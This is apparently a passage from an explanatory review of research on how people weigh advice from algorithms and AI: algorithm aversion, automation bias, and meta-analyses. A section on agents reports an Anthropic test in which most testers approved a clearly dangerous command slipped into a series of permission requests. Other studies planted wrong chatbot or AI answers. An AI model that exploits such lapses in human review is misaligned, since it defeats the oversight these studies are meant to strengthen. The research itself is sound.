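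The two groups differed in more than expertise. The professionals were older on average, 67 of the 70 were men, and they were competing for an iPad while the public competed for $10. Still, the result fits an earlier finding that Logg and colleagues cite, that experienced lawyers gave less weight than law students to a second opinion about a case's likely verdict. The security professionals also discounted human advice, so they seem to have been resisting advice in general more than algorithms in particular.

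Professionals can be just as reluctant to take advice from a modern AI system. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an online experiment in which dermatologists made a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. In 1,384 cases the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the correct answer in only 139 of them (10%). The same reluctance helped when the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the correct diagnosis in 487 of 569 such cases (86%). None of the dermatologists received advice from a colleague, so we can't tell whether a person would have persuaded them more often. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) similarly summarises the wider research as showing that experts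 tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices tend to follow poor ones.

### What "algorithm" meant to the participants

The algorithm in the label experiments by Logg and colleagues averaged human guesses and was not trained on data about songs or body weight. Its influence on participants depended on what they imagined an algorithm to be, so the researchers asked 226 people to define the word. The most common kind of answer (42%) was mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and another 26% described a step-by-step procedure. People who thought of algorithms this way may have given the advice more weight because they expected careful arithmetic, which they might not expect from a chatbot.

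The human advisers were ordinary participants. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer a human expert to a peer by more than they prefer an algorithm to a peer. In the experiment that described the human adviser as "another participant", some of the extra weight people gave the algorithm may have been reasonable, because one stranger's guess deserves less weight than a calculation that might draw on many. The first three experiments are less open to this objection because they described the human advice as coming from groups of people.

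Nobody in these experiments saw the algorithm make a mistake before deciding how far to trust it. Logg and colleagues defend this design by pointing out that people make many important decisions without feedback. Forecasts about the climate or a war may take decades to check, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In the first experiment, the advice was off by one pound, yet people moved less than halfway towards it. They could not have known how accurate it was, but the participants who knew that their algorithm drew on 314 people's estimates also gave it too little weight. In these tasks, the preference for algorithms made people more accurate because it partly offset their habit of taking too little advice.

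### Labels that mention AI

People don't reliably prefer advice labelled as coming from "AI" or "ChatGPT". Just before the 2024 Olympics, Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues (2026, *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*) asked 273 people, many of them active in the sports concerned, to estimate teams' chances of winning football, handball and field hockey matches. For some matches, participants first saw a probability labelled as an expert's or an AI's. The researchers had actually derived a realistic figure from betting odds and shifted it up or down, so that the high and low versions were about 15 points apart.

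People who saw the high version gave estimates 4.75 points higher than people who saw the low one, about a third of the difference between the two versions. The effect was 1.3 points larger under the AI label than under the expert label, but this could be chance (p = .16). Participants were also slightly more confident in their estimates when the figure carried the AI label. Yet when asked at the end which source had helped most, more participants named the expert (29%) than the AI (17%), and 51% said neither. Participants earned nothing for accuracy, which may have made the source matter less.

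Many label experiments collect only opinions of this kind, and these often favour the human. *Me vs. the machine?* reports that people judged the same ChatGPT-written advice less effective, lower in quality and less authentic when they knew its source than when they thought another online worker had written it. They were also less inclined to recommend following it. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, people found advice more credible when it supposedly came from a licensed nurse than from an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT, but whether the advice matched their intuitions mattered more. Antoniou, however, found no systematic preference for human answers.

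People who seem to dislike AI advice may partly dislike how it is written. For *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote financial advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. They showed it to 285 US adults with a correct label, a wrong one or none. People rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, and on eight of ten when there was no label. They also rated advice in the AI style higher for quality and fit with the situation when it was labeled as an expert's than when it had no label. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), labels mainly changed how knowledgeable the source seemed, while the writing style mainly changed how people judged the message.

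People's beliefs about who wrote a piece of advice can be closely tied to which advice they prefer, even when those beliefs are wrong. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI-written psychological advice from an expert's, but 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. The belief may not have caused the preference, because they may have liked one answer better and then concluded that the expert wrote it.

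### Live advice from people and language models

In other experiments, people receive real advice from each source. This is closer to ordinary use, but the advice is no longer identical, so a language model may have more influence because its advice is better or more persuasive. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article an AI had written rather than a person. The students then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or another student, and gave more weight to GPT-4's estimates, which were also more accurate. They gave linguistics experts less weight than ChatGPT in the main experiment, but students in a later experiment gave the experts more.

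In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less effectively.

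People can also trust a language model more than a person without being influenced more by it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave participants a chance to win £97 and asked how much they would donate to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody, and the researchers truthfully told them whether their adviser was an AI or a person. Participants rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, by about 0.9 standard deviations on each measure. But they pledged an average of £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and these differences could be due to chance.

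This result does not show that people gave the two advisers equal weight. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £37 and the humans' £36, so following either one closely would have led to almost the same amount.

### The pension experiment

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* by giving people very different recommendations. Their experiment ran in spring 2024 with 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who chose their own workplace pension investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, saw a recommendation from an AI system, and could then revise the portfolio. Participants could earn a bonus of up to 30,000 won, depending on the simulated returns of their final portfolio.

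The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to receive a cautious recommendation from GPT-4o and half to receive a riskier one from GPT-4 Turbo. For example, the cautious portfolio put 5% into one very-high-risk product, compared with 30% in the riskier portfolio. Half of each group also saw a short explanation. Participants knew that the recommendation came from an AI, but not which one.

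The usual weight on advice compares single numbers, and a portfolio here has eleven. The researchers therefore measured how far each person moved along the straight line from their first portfolio to the recommended one. If p is the first portfolio, f the final one and r the recommendation, then

weight on advice = (f − p) · (r − p) / |r − p|²

where the dot means multiplying the changes product by product and adding up the results. Suppose someone starts with everything in savings, and the AI recommends 40% savings, 40% bonds and 20% shares. Moving to 70% savings, 20% bonds and 10% shares gives a weight of 0.5. Moving to 70% savings and 30% shares gives 0.43, because part of that change has nothing to do with the recommendation.

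Of the 400 participants, 81% revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards the recommendation. The average weight on the advice was 0.51 among those who revised, or 0.41 counting those who changed nothing as zero. The lower figure is close to the average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found across earlier advice-taking experiments, so these employees seem to have treated the AI much as people usually treat an adviser. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and nobody in the pension experiment received human advice. Choi and colleagues say that it is not a direct test of algorithm aversion.

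The random assignment does show that the content of the advice mattered. The difference between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. People's changes were also related to the recommendation they had received and not to the one they hadn't seen, so they weren't just rearranging their money after a second look. The explanation made no detectable difference. People who received the riskier advice ended up with riskier portfolios and higher expected returns, but there was no detectable difference in return relative to risk.

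People's opinion of their own work mattered here too, as it did when Logg and colleagues made participants choose between a model and themselves. After the task, 27% of participants said their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, although only 3% of participants had such a portfolio. Those who were wrong about this closed 14% of the distance to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios about as much as the others did, but less of the change was toward the AI's recommendation. The researchers asked the question after the decision, so some people may have praised their first portfolio to justify sticking with it.

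## The view that people follow machine advice even when it is wrong

An average weight on advice of about 0.4 doesn't show how people respond when the advice is wrong, even if it seems cautious. According to this view, the main danger for oversight is that people defer too much. Organisations put a person in charge of an AI system partly to catch its mistakes, and someone who accepts all of its output can't do that.

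Psychologists use the term automation bias for following a machine's output, or failing to check it, when available evidence shows that it is wrong. An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. The duty manager would commit one by sending a resident's whole record because the model recommended it, despite a note open on the desk forbidding it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. If the care home's assistant normally warns about callers who aren't on the consent list but fails to do so one day, the manager may send the record without checking the list.

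The idea came from aviation research. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people do simulated flight tasks and gave some of them a computerised aid that monitored events and was usually right. People with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag than people without it, and many followed its wrong prompts even when their other instruments showed otherwise. The same year, Jaap Dijkstra reported that people often agreed with wrong advice from an expert system, a program built on specialists' knowledge. Neither the flight aid nor the expert system was similar to modern models that learn from data.

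Doctors make errors of commission too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Nobody rated mammograms without suggestions, so part of each gap may be due to correct suggestions improving the ratings.

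### Puzzles with a sabotaged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include people who worked alone. They ran three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, to test for "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

The participants solved seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) next to each puzzle, which they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

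People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The people with the chatbot were more confident than those working alone (77 versus 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

How many people did the wrong answers lead astray? Participants who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it 80% of the time, but that figure is too high, because the wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better guide. It includes puzzles for which people never opened the chat, though, and they opened it only 53% of the time when it was set to be wrong. If an unopened chat made no difference, the wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it:

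(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27

The chatbot's advice seems to have caused people to miss more than half of the puzzles they would have solved alone. This is a rough estimate, because people may have asked for help with the puzzles they found hardest.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made everyone less accurate, but Shaw and Nave found no reliable sign that it changed how well people distinguished right advice from wrong.

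The third experiment tested a remedy. Of 450 participants, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, and accepted correct advice slightly more often. These are the accuracy figures for the first and third experiments:

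| Condition | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduce surrender without eliminating it. The table suggests a less hopeful reading, because paid participants also did much better alone, and with wrong advice they still scored 19 points below that level, compared with 12 points for unpaid participants. The paid participants may have rejected more bad advice mainly because they were solving more of the puzzles themselves. Both gaps are imprecise because each person worked on only one puzzle alone. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Feedback may matter, though, because when Jones and colleagues gave participants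 wrong advice four times, it had little effect on trust until people learned the correct answers.

People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them in the first experiment, but not in the second.

### Physicians with and without planted errors

Puzzles designed to mislead are an unusual test, and participants had no professional reason to be careful. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers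 planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors did not lower scores on the three patients whose recommendations were correct, they lowered scores on the affected patients by about 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

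The trial shows that bad advice can still influence physicians after 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. It also had no group working without AI, so we can't tell whether the physicians given wrong recommendations did worse than they would have done alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded each physician's answer before showing a language model's, which makes the harm from wrong advice easier to see. The 46 participants, who worked in dermatology in 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the model's answer, which it based on a search of medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, with sources cited. They judged whether each cited source supported the model's answer, then kept or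 changed their own. The researchers planted no errors, so the wrong advice consisted of the model's real mistakes.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Out of 736 answers, they changed 110 from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. They adopted the model's answer in 64.3% of the cases where only the model had been right, and kept their own in 64.6% of the cases where only they had been right. The dermatologists in the earlier study of AI diagnosis switched to the AI's answer in only 10% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right.

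Citations are meant to help an overseer check the model, but physicians gave up a correct answer more often when the citations seemed to support the model's wrong one. They kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one seemed to. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign convincing citations, so physicians who were already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources more generously.

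### Reviewing suggestions for a living

Many people who oversee AI approve or correct a long series of routine suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked each value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made on the same task.

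Workers caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the values taken from the wrong year or category. They caught 31% of the errors they could recognise only by applying the definitions in the instructions, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. The duty manager would probably spot a wrong name on a record request sooner than a recommendation that breaks the consent rule in a less obvious way.

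A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's results, but their participants earned money for every correct answer and found out immediately when they were wrong. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, which is surprising if people quickly learn to trust or distrust a system. The workers received no feedback, so some may not have noticed that the early suggestions were wrong.

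Some workers had to supply the correct value whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong. They flagged fewer suggestions and missed more errors, as expected if they were avoiding extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct values, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66% for those who only had to flag errors).

A week earlier, a survey had asked 1,230 of the workers about their attitudes to AI. The sceptics were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. People can't be randomly assigned to be sceptical, so this doesn't show that making reviewers more suspicious would improve their accuracy.

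Beck and colleagues had no group that extracted the figures without AI, so some of the missed errors may reflect the difficulty of the task more than deference to the AI. One of the AI's suggestions was correct, but seeing why required knowing about two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Only 21% of workers marked it correctly, and most wrongly rejected it.

### When following the machine is reasonable

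Defenders of deference reply that it is sensible to follow a system that is usually right, even though this will sometimes lead to mistakes. Shaw and Nave agree that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". Their participants had good reason to expect a well-known chatbot to handle short puzzles, and could not have known that the researchers had sabotaged it.

The figures from Chanda and colleagues support this reply. In 219 cases, only the physician or only the model was right at first, and the model was right in 171 of these (78%). A physician who knew only that the model disagreed would have done well to switch. Their counts also imply that the model was right on 87.5% of the questions, so physicians would have beaten the 82.6% they achieved if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

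To tell whether someone who adopted a wrong answer showed automation bias, we need to know whether they could have caught the error with the evidence and time they had. A physician who gave up a correct diagnosis because a source seemed to contradict it had at least looked at the source, and Chanda and colleagues describe the physicians' reliance as discriminating rather than blind. A physician who never opened the source would be a better example of the bias, even if the model was right.

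The same reasoning applies to published error rates, because researchers divide by different totals. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists adopted a harmful error in 10% of the cases where they could have. The other 90% includes some cases where the pathologist would have been wrong anyway, so even the 10% figure may make pathologists look more resistant to wrong advice than they were.

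In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The advice moved them across an important 25% threshold in 67 of 560 assessments. They went from right to wrong in 38 of these and from wrong to right in 29, so on this measure the advice did more harm than good. The researchers report an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right. Time pressure did not change this rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

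How far someone should defer to a machine also depends on whether they can tell its good answers from its bad ones, because that determines how accurate the two are together. A hospital might reasonably prefer physicians who accept nearly everything an excellent model recommends, but it would then have little reason to rely on them to catch the model's mistakes.

### Approving what an agent wants to do

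AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice, have made this kind of oversight routine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

The 97% figure is consistent with automation bias but doesn't establish it. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who rejects every dangerous command and nothing else will approve 99.9% of commands, while someone who clicks "yes" without reading will approve 100%. To tell them apart, we need to know what each does with the dangerous command. Users reject plans more often, which shows that they are willing to say no, but they may reject a plan because they want the work done differently,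 which has little to do with safety.

In a test run by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

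This is stronger evidence than the approval rate, because the danger was visible in the request. It also fits the idea that people stop reading after a long run of harmless prompts. That habit is partly reasonable, since 50 safe commands are a reason to expect the next to be safe, but a single bad command can delete a company's data.

The testers had less at stake than ordinary users because they worked in an environment built for the study, and they may have approved commands that they would have refused on their own projects. Anthropic did not report whether they could recognise the dangerous command when asked directly, so we can't tell whether they approved it because they didn't read it or because they didn't understand it. The company also published the results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, and it had a commercial interest in showing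 that people review badly.

Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. An earlier Anthropic study, described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often.

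However, approving commands is only one way to oversee an agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something seems unusual, though The Decoder describes the increase as small. A user who watches the work and steps in occasionally may catch more problems than a user who approves every line. The approval figures don't show whether this is true, because they don't record what the user noticed before or after clicking.

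### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act names automation bias in Article 14, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. Paragraph 4(b) applies this particularly to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions. Providers have to do this "as appropriate and proportionate", which is a weaker requirement than showing that overseers catch errors.

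The requirement does not apply yet. Under the amended *Article 113*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under Annex I, such as some medical devices. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explanation by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

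Legal scholars doubt that the law should focus on making people aware of the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. The experiments give this criticism some support. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when given bad recommendations. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more requests they had already seen. An employer can change how many requests a reviewer sees in an hour, but the software's provider may be unable to.

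## The view that the reaction depends on the task and the comparison

Many researchers now think that aversion and appreciation are both real and occur under different conditions. The same person might accept an algorithm's sales forecast but want a doctor to make a diagnosis, and might prefer an algorithm's advice to a stranger's but not to a specialist's. This view could explain almost any result, so it is useful only if its supporters can predict which conditions produce which reaction.

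### Capability and personal treatment

In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), Qin and colleagues propose the Capability–Personalization Framework, in which people prefer AI to a human when they think AI is more capable at the task and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. People tend to favour AI for predicting a product's sales, because they think it does better and nobody needs individual attention. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, because they want someone to consider their own case or taste. They also prefer a human to run an experiment with human participants, which needs little personal treatment, because AI has not yet proved capable of it.

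Qin and colleagues tested the framework on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the setting called for personal treatment. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the average response to AI minus the average response to a human, divided by the standard deviation of the responses, so positive values favour AI. The average effect was 0.27 where AI seemed more capable than people and personal treatment seemed unnecessary, and −0.50 in all other settings.

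If people rate advisers on a seven-point scale and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an effect of 0.27 puts AI 0.4 points ahead of the human, and an effect of −0.50 puts it 0.75 points behind. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, a random person who rated the AI gives a higher rating than a random person who rated the human 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second. These differences are real, but many people react the other way.

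The paper's supplement, also titled *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, gives results for all four combinations after removing eight outliers. The last column shows the range that should contain 80% of new results:

| AI seems more capable | Personal treatment seems necessary | Effect sizes | Average d | Range for new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 106 | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | 27 | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
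| No | Yes | 181 | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | 92 | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the framework, but the ranges are wide. In the first row, roughly one new result in five should show aversion even though both conditions for appreciation hold. The second row is the most direct test of the claim about personal treatment, because it is the only one where people prefer a human to an AI that seems more capable. It is also the smallest group, with 27 effect sizes from 14 samples.

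### A second synthesis

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found an average of −0.21, a mild preference for humans. On a seven-point scale, that would put AI about 0.3 points behind humans. According to the *Descriptive Statistics* that accompany the paper, 95% of new results should fall between −1.20 and 0.78, so about a third should favour AI.

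The two syntheses are closer than they look. Qin and colleagues divided their studies into groups before averaging and never offered −0.50 as a general figure. If we weight the four groups in the table by their number of effect sizes, the average is −0.23, or −0.28 with the outliers included and the groups split at the median ratings. These averages are crude but close to −0.21.

An overall average also depends on which tasks researchers happen to study. If a share a of the results comes from settings where people appreciate AI, the framework's two figures imply

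average d = 0.27a − 0.50(1 − a)

The average is −0.21 when 38% of results come from such settings, and it rises to zero when 65% do. So if researchers switched from studying diagnosis to studying sales forecasting, the average aversion they measure could disappear even if people's attitudes to algorithms stayed the same.

This complicates the second synthesis's finding that aversion has shrunk. The average was −0.33 before 2010, −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards, so the decline was not steady. People may have become used to AI, or AI may have improved, but researchers may also have changed their tasks and methods. The newest articles in the synthesis date from 2023, and the newest that Qin and colleagues list dates from 2022, so both provide little evidence about how people react to today's language models.

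Since 2020, people have rated AI's performance and competence about the same as humans' (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) have still slightly favoured humans. This fits the idea that people can think AI is capable and still not want to use it.

The syntheses contradict each other about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to robots, at −0.83 compared with −0.24 for algorithms. The second figure is based on only 13 effect sizes. The syntheses also cover different kinds of studies. Zehnle and colleagues studied consumers and drew about 60% of their effect sizes from marketing and information systems, while Qin and colleagues included studies of job interviews, news writing and management. Qin and colleagues also found stronger appreciation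 in countries with low unemployment, and stronger aversion in countries with high education and internet use.

### Objective and subjective tasks

An earlier explanation was that people trust algorithms with facts and numbers but not with taste or feeling. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes six experiments on this idea, two of them online field studies with more than 56,000 people. One field study used four Facebook advertisements that offered financial or dating advice from a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithm version. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. The "algorithm" was just a word in an advertisement, and a click shows interest in advice rather than willingness to follow it.

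Dating and finance differ in many ways besides objectivity, so experiments that change only the description of a task are more informative. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) compared another pair of advertisements, both for dating advice from an algorithm. Only one said that studies show objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose a date, and more people clicked on that one.

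Castelo and colleagues also asked people to predict the value of a stock index with an algorithm's help. They told some participants that share prices depend on numerical indicators and others that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. But when participants first read that algorithms can compose music and understand emotions, the averages were 0.36 and 0.40, and the task description no longer made a difference. So people seem to avoid algorithms for subjective tasks because they think a machine lacks the necessary abilities. In the later framework's terms, both descriptions changed how capable the algorithm seemed.

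The matchmaking experiment by Logg and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this, because participants gave more weight to an algorithm's predictions about romantic attraction than to other people's. But the human predictions came from a group of 48 ordinary people, and participants could combine the advice with their own estimate. Someone choosing a dating service may instead be imagining a skilled matchmaker.

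Across many studies, a task's objectivity predicts people's reactions less well than these experiments suggest. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qin and colleagues had 13 coders rate 93 settings for how much logical reasoning and how much emotion they involved. Neither rating predicted appreciation, whether they substituted it for capability or for personal treatment, or used both ratings together.

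### The worry about being treated as an average case

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, explain people's preference for human medical care by "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will miss what is special about a patient. In Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg, the formula really does miss something, but a patient may prefer human care merely because they suspect a machine will.

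Participants read about human and automated providers for stress assessment, skin cancer screening, emergency triage and heart surgery, with figures on each provider's performance. They were less likely to use an automated provider than a comparable human one, and would pay more to switch from an automated provider to a human than the other way round. People who saw themselves as more unique were more resistant to automated providers.

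The resistance disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, when participants were choosing for someone else, and when the AI supported a human's decision instead of replacing it. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the correlation with feeling unique. The last two situations are close to an overseer's, since the duty manager decides about a resident's record and the assistant only recommends. A resident might object to the model for reasons that do not occur to the manager. MIT Sloan describes a similar split in hiring, where a recruiter may see sorting CVs as impersonal work and an applicant may not.

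A commentary on the paper pointed out that participants preferred the AI when it outperformed the human. Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* (2020). They agreed that people don't always reject AI and said they had never claimed otherwise. They argued that people count an automated provider as a drawback, which better performance or a lower price can outweigh.

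One of their studies measured that trade-off. People chose among human and robotic providers that were 81%, 84% or 87% accurate and cost $20, $40 or $60. Whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy mattered almost as much, and price mattered much less. But people differed a lot in how they valued a robotic provider. The average was −30 on the study's scale, with a standard deviation of 52. If those values follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the robot.

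Zehnle and colleagues found less aversion in studies where the AI took account of people's uniqueness (−0.13) than in studies where it did not (−0.24). The difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant.

### What the experiment compares

The disagreement between studies also comes from choices that have little to do with the task. Zehnle and colleagues recorded several of them:

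| Feature of the study | Average d |
|---|---|
| Human alternative is an expert | −0.27 |
| Human alternative is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |
| Each participant judges both AI and human | −0.38 |
| Each participant judges only one | −0.19 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |

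The studies being compared also differ in other ways, so no single row shows cause and effect, but the first two rows still explain a good deal. About 81% of the effect sizes came from comparisons with an expert, such as a doctor or financial adviser. When the alternative was an ordinary person, there was no aversion on average. Someone can prefer a doctor to an algorithm, and the algorithm to a neighbour, without contradiction.

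However, people aren't always averse to an algorithm when the alternative is an expert. The human answers in Antoniou's experiment supposedly came from economists, and people still did not favour them over a chatbot's.

How much control people keep may help explain why Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues reached such different conclusions. In the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who chose the model handed over every paid forecast to it. In most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues, participants could move as far towards the advice as they liked. Schaap and colleagues (2025) varied both how much control people kept and how much they stood to gain in three experiments with 841 people, on finance and dating. They found little sign that people avoid algorithms by default. Control and benefits both mattered, and people weighed them differently in different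 settings.

People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgment, or when they have seen it make mistakes. But the effect of feedback may depend on how preference is measured. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, note that people who forecast from a list of facts, such as a student's test scores, prefer the algorithm until they get feedback and then prefer human judgment. Studies of time series, in which people extend a run of past figures such as monthly sales, had reported the opposite. The first group of studies asked people to choose a forecaster, while the second measured how much they used advice, so the measures rather than the tasks could explain the different results.

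### Saying one thing and doing another

People's stated preferences can be a poor guide to what they use. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, tested this with 216 people in the United Kingdom. Participants used facts about a patient to judge whether the patient had cardiovascular disease, and match statistics to judge whether the home football team had won. They answered 20 questions of each kind and earned 20 pence for each correct answer. They received advice from a model trained on six of the twelve facts they could see.

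Half of the participants chose who would select those six facts. They picked an algorithm 20% of the time, an expert 32% and a combination of the two 48%. The researchers randomly assigned the other participants one of the three methods. The six facts, and therefore the advice, were actually the same whatever the method.

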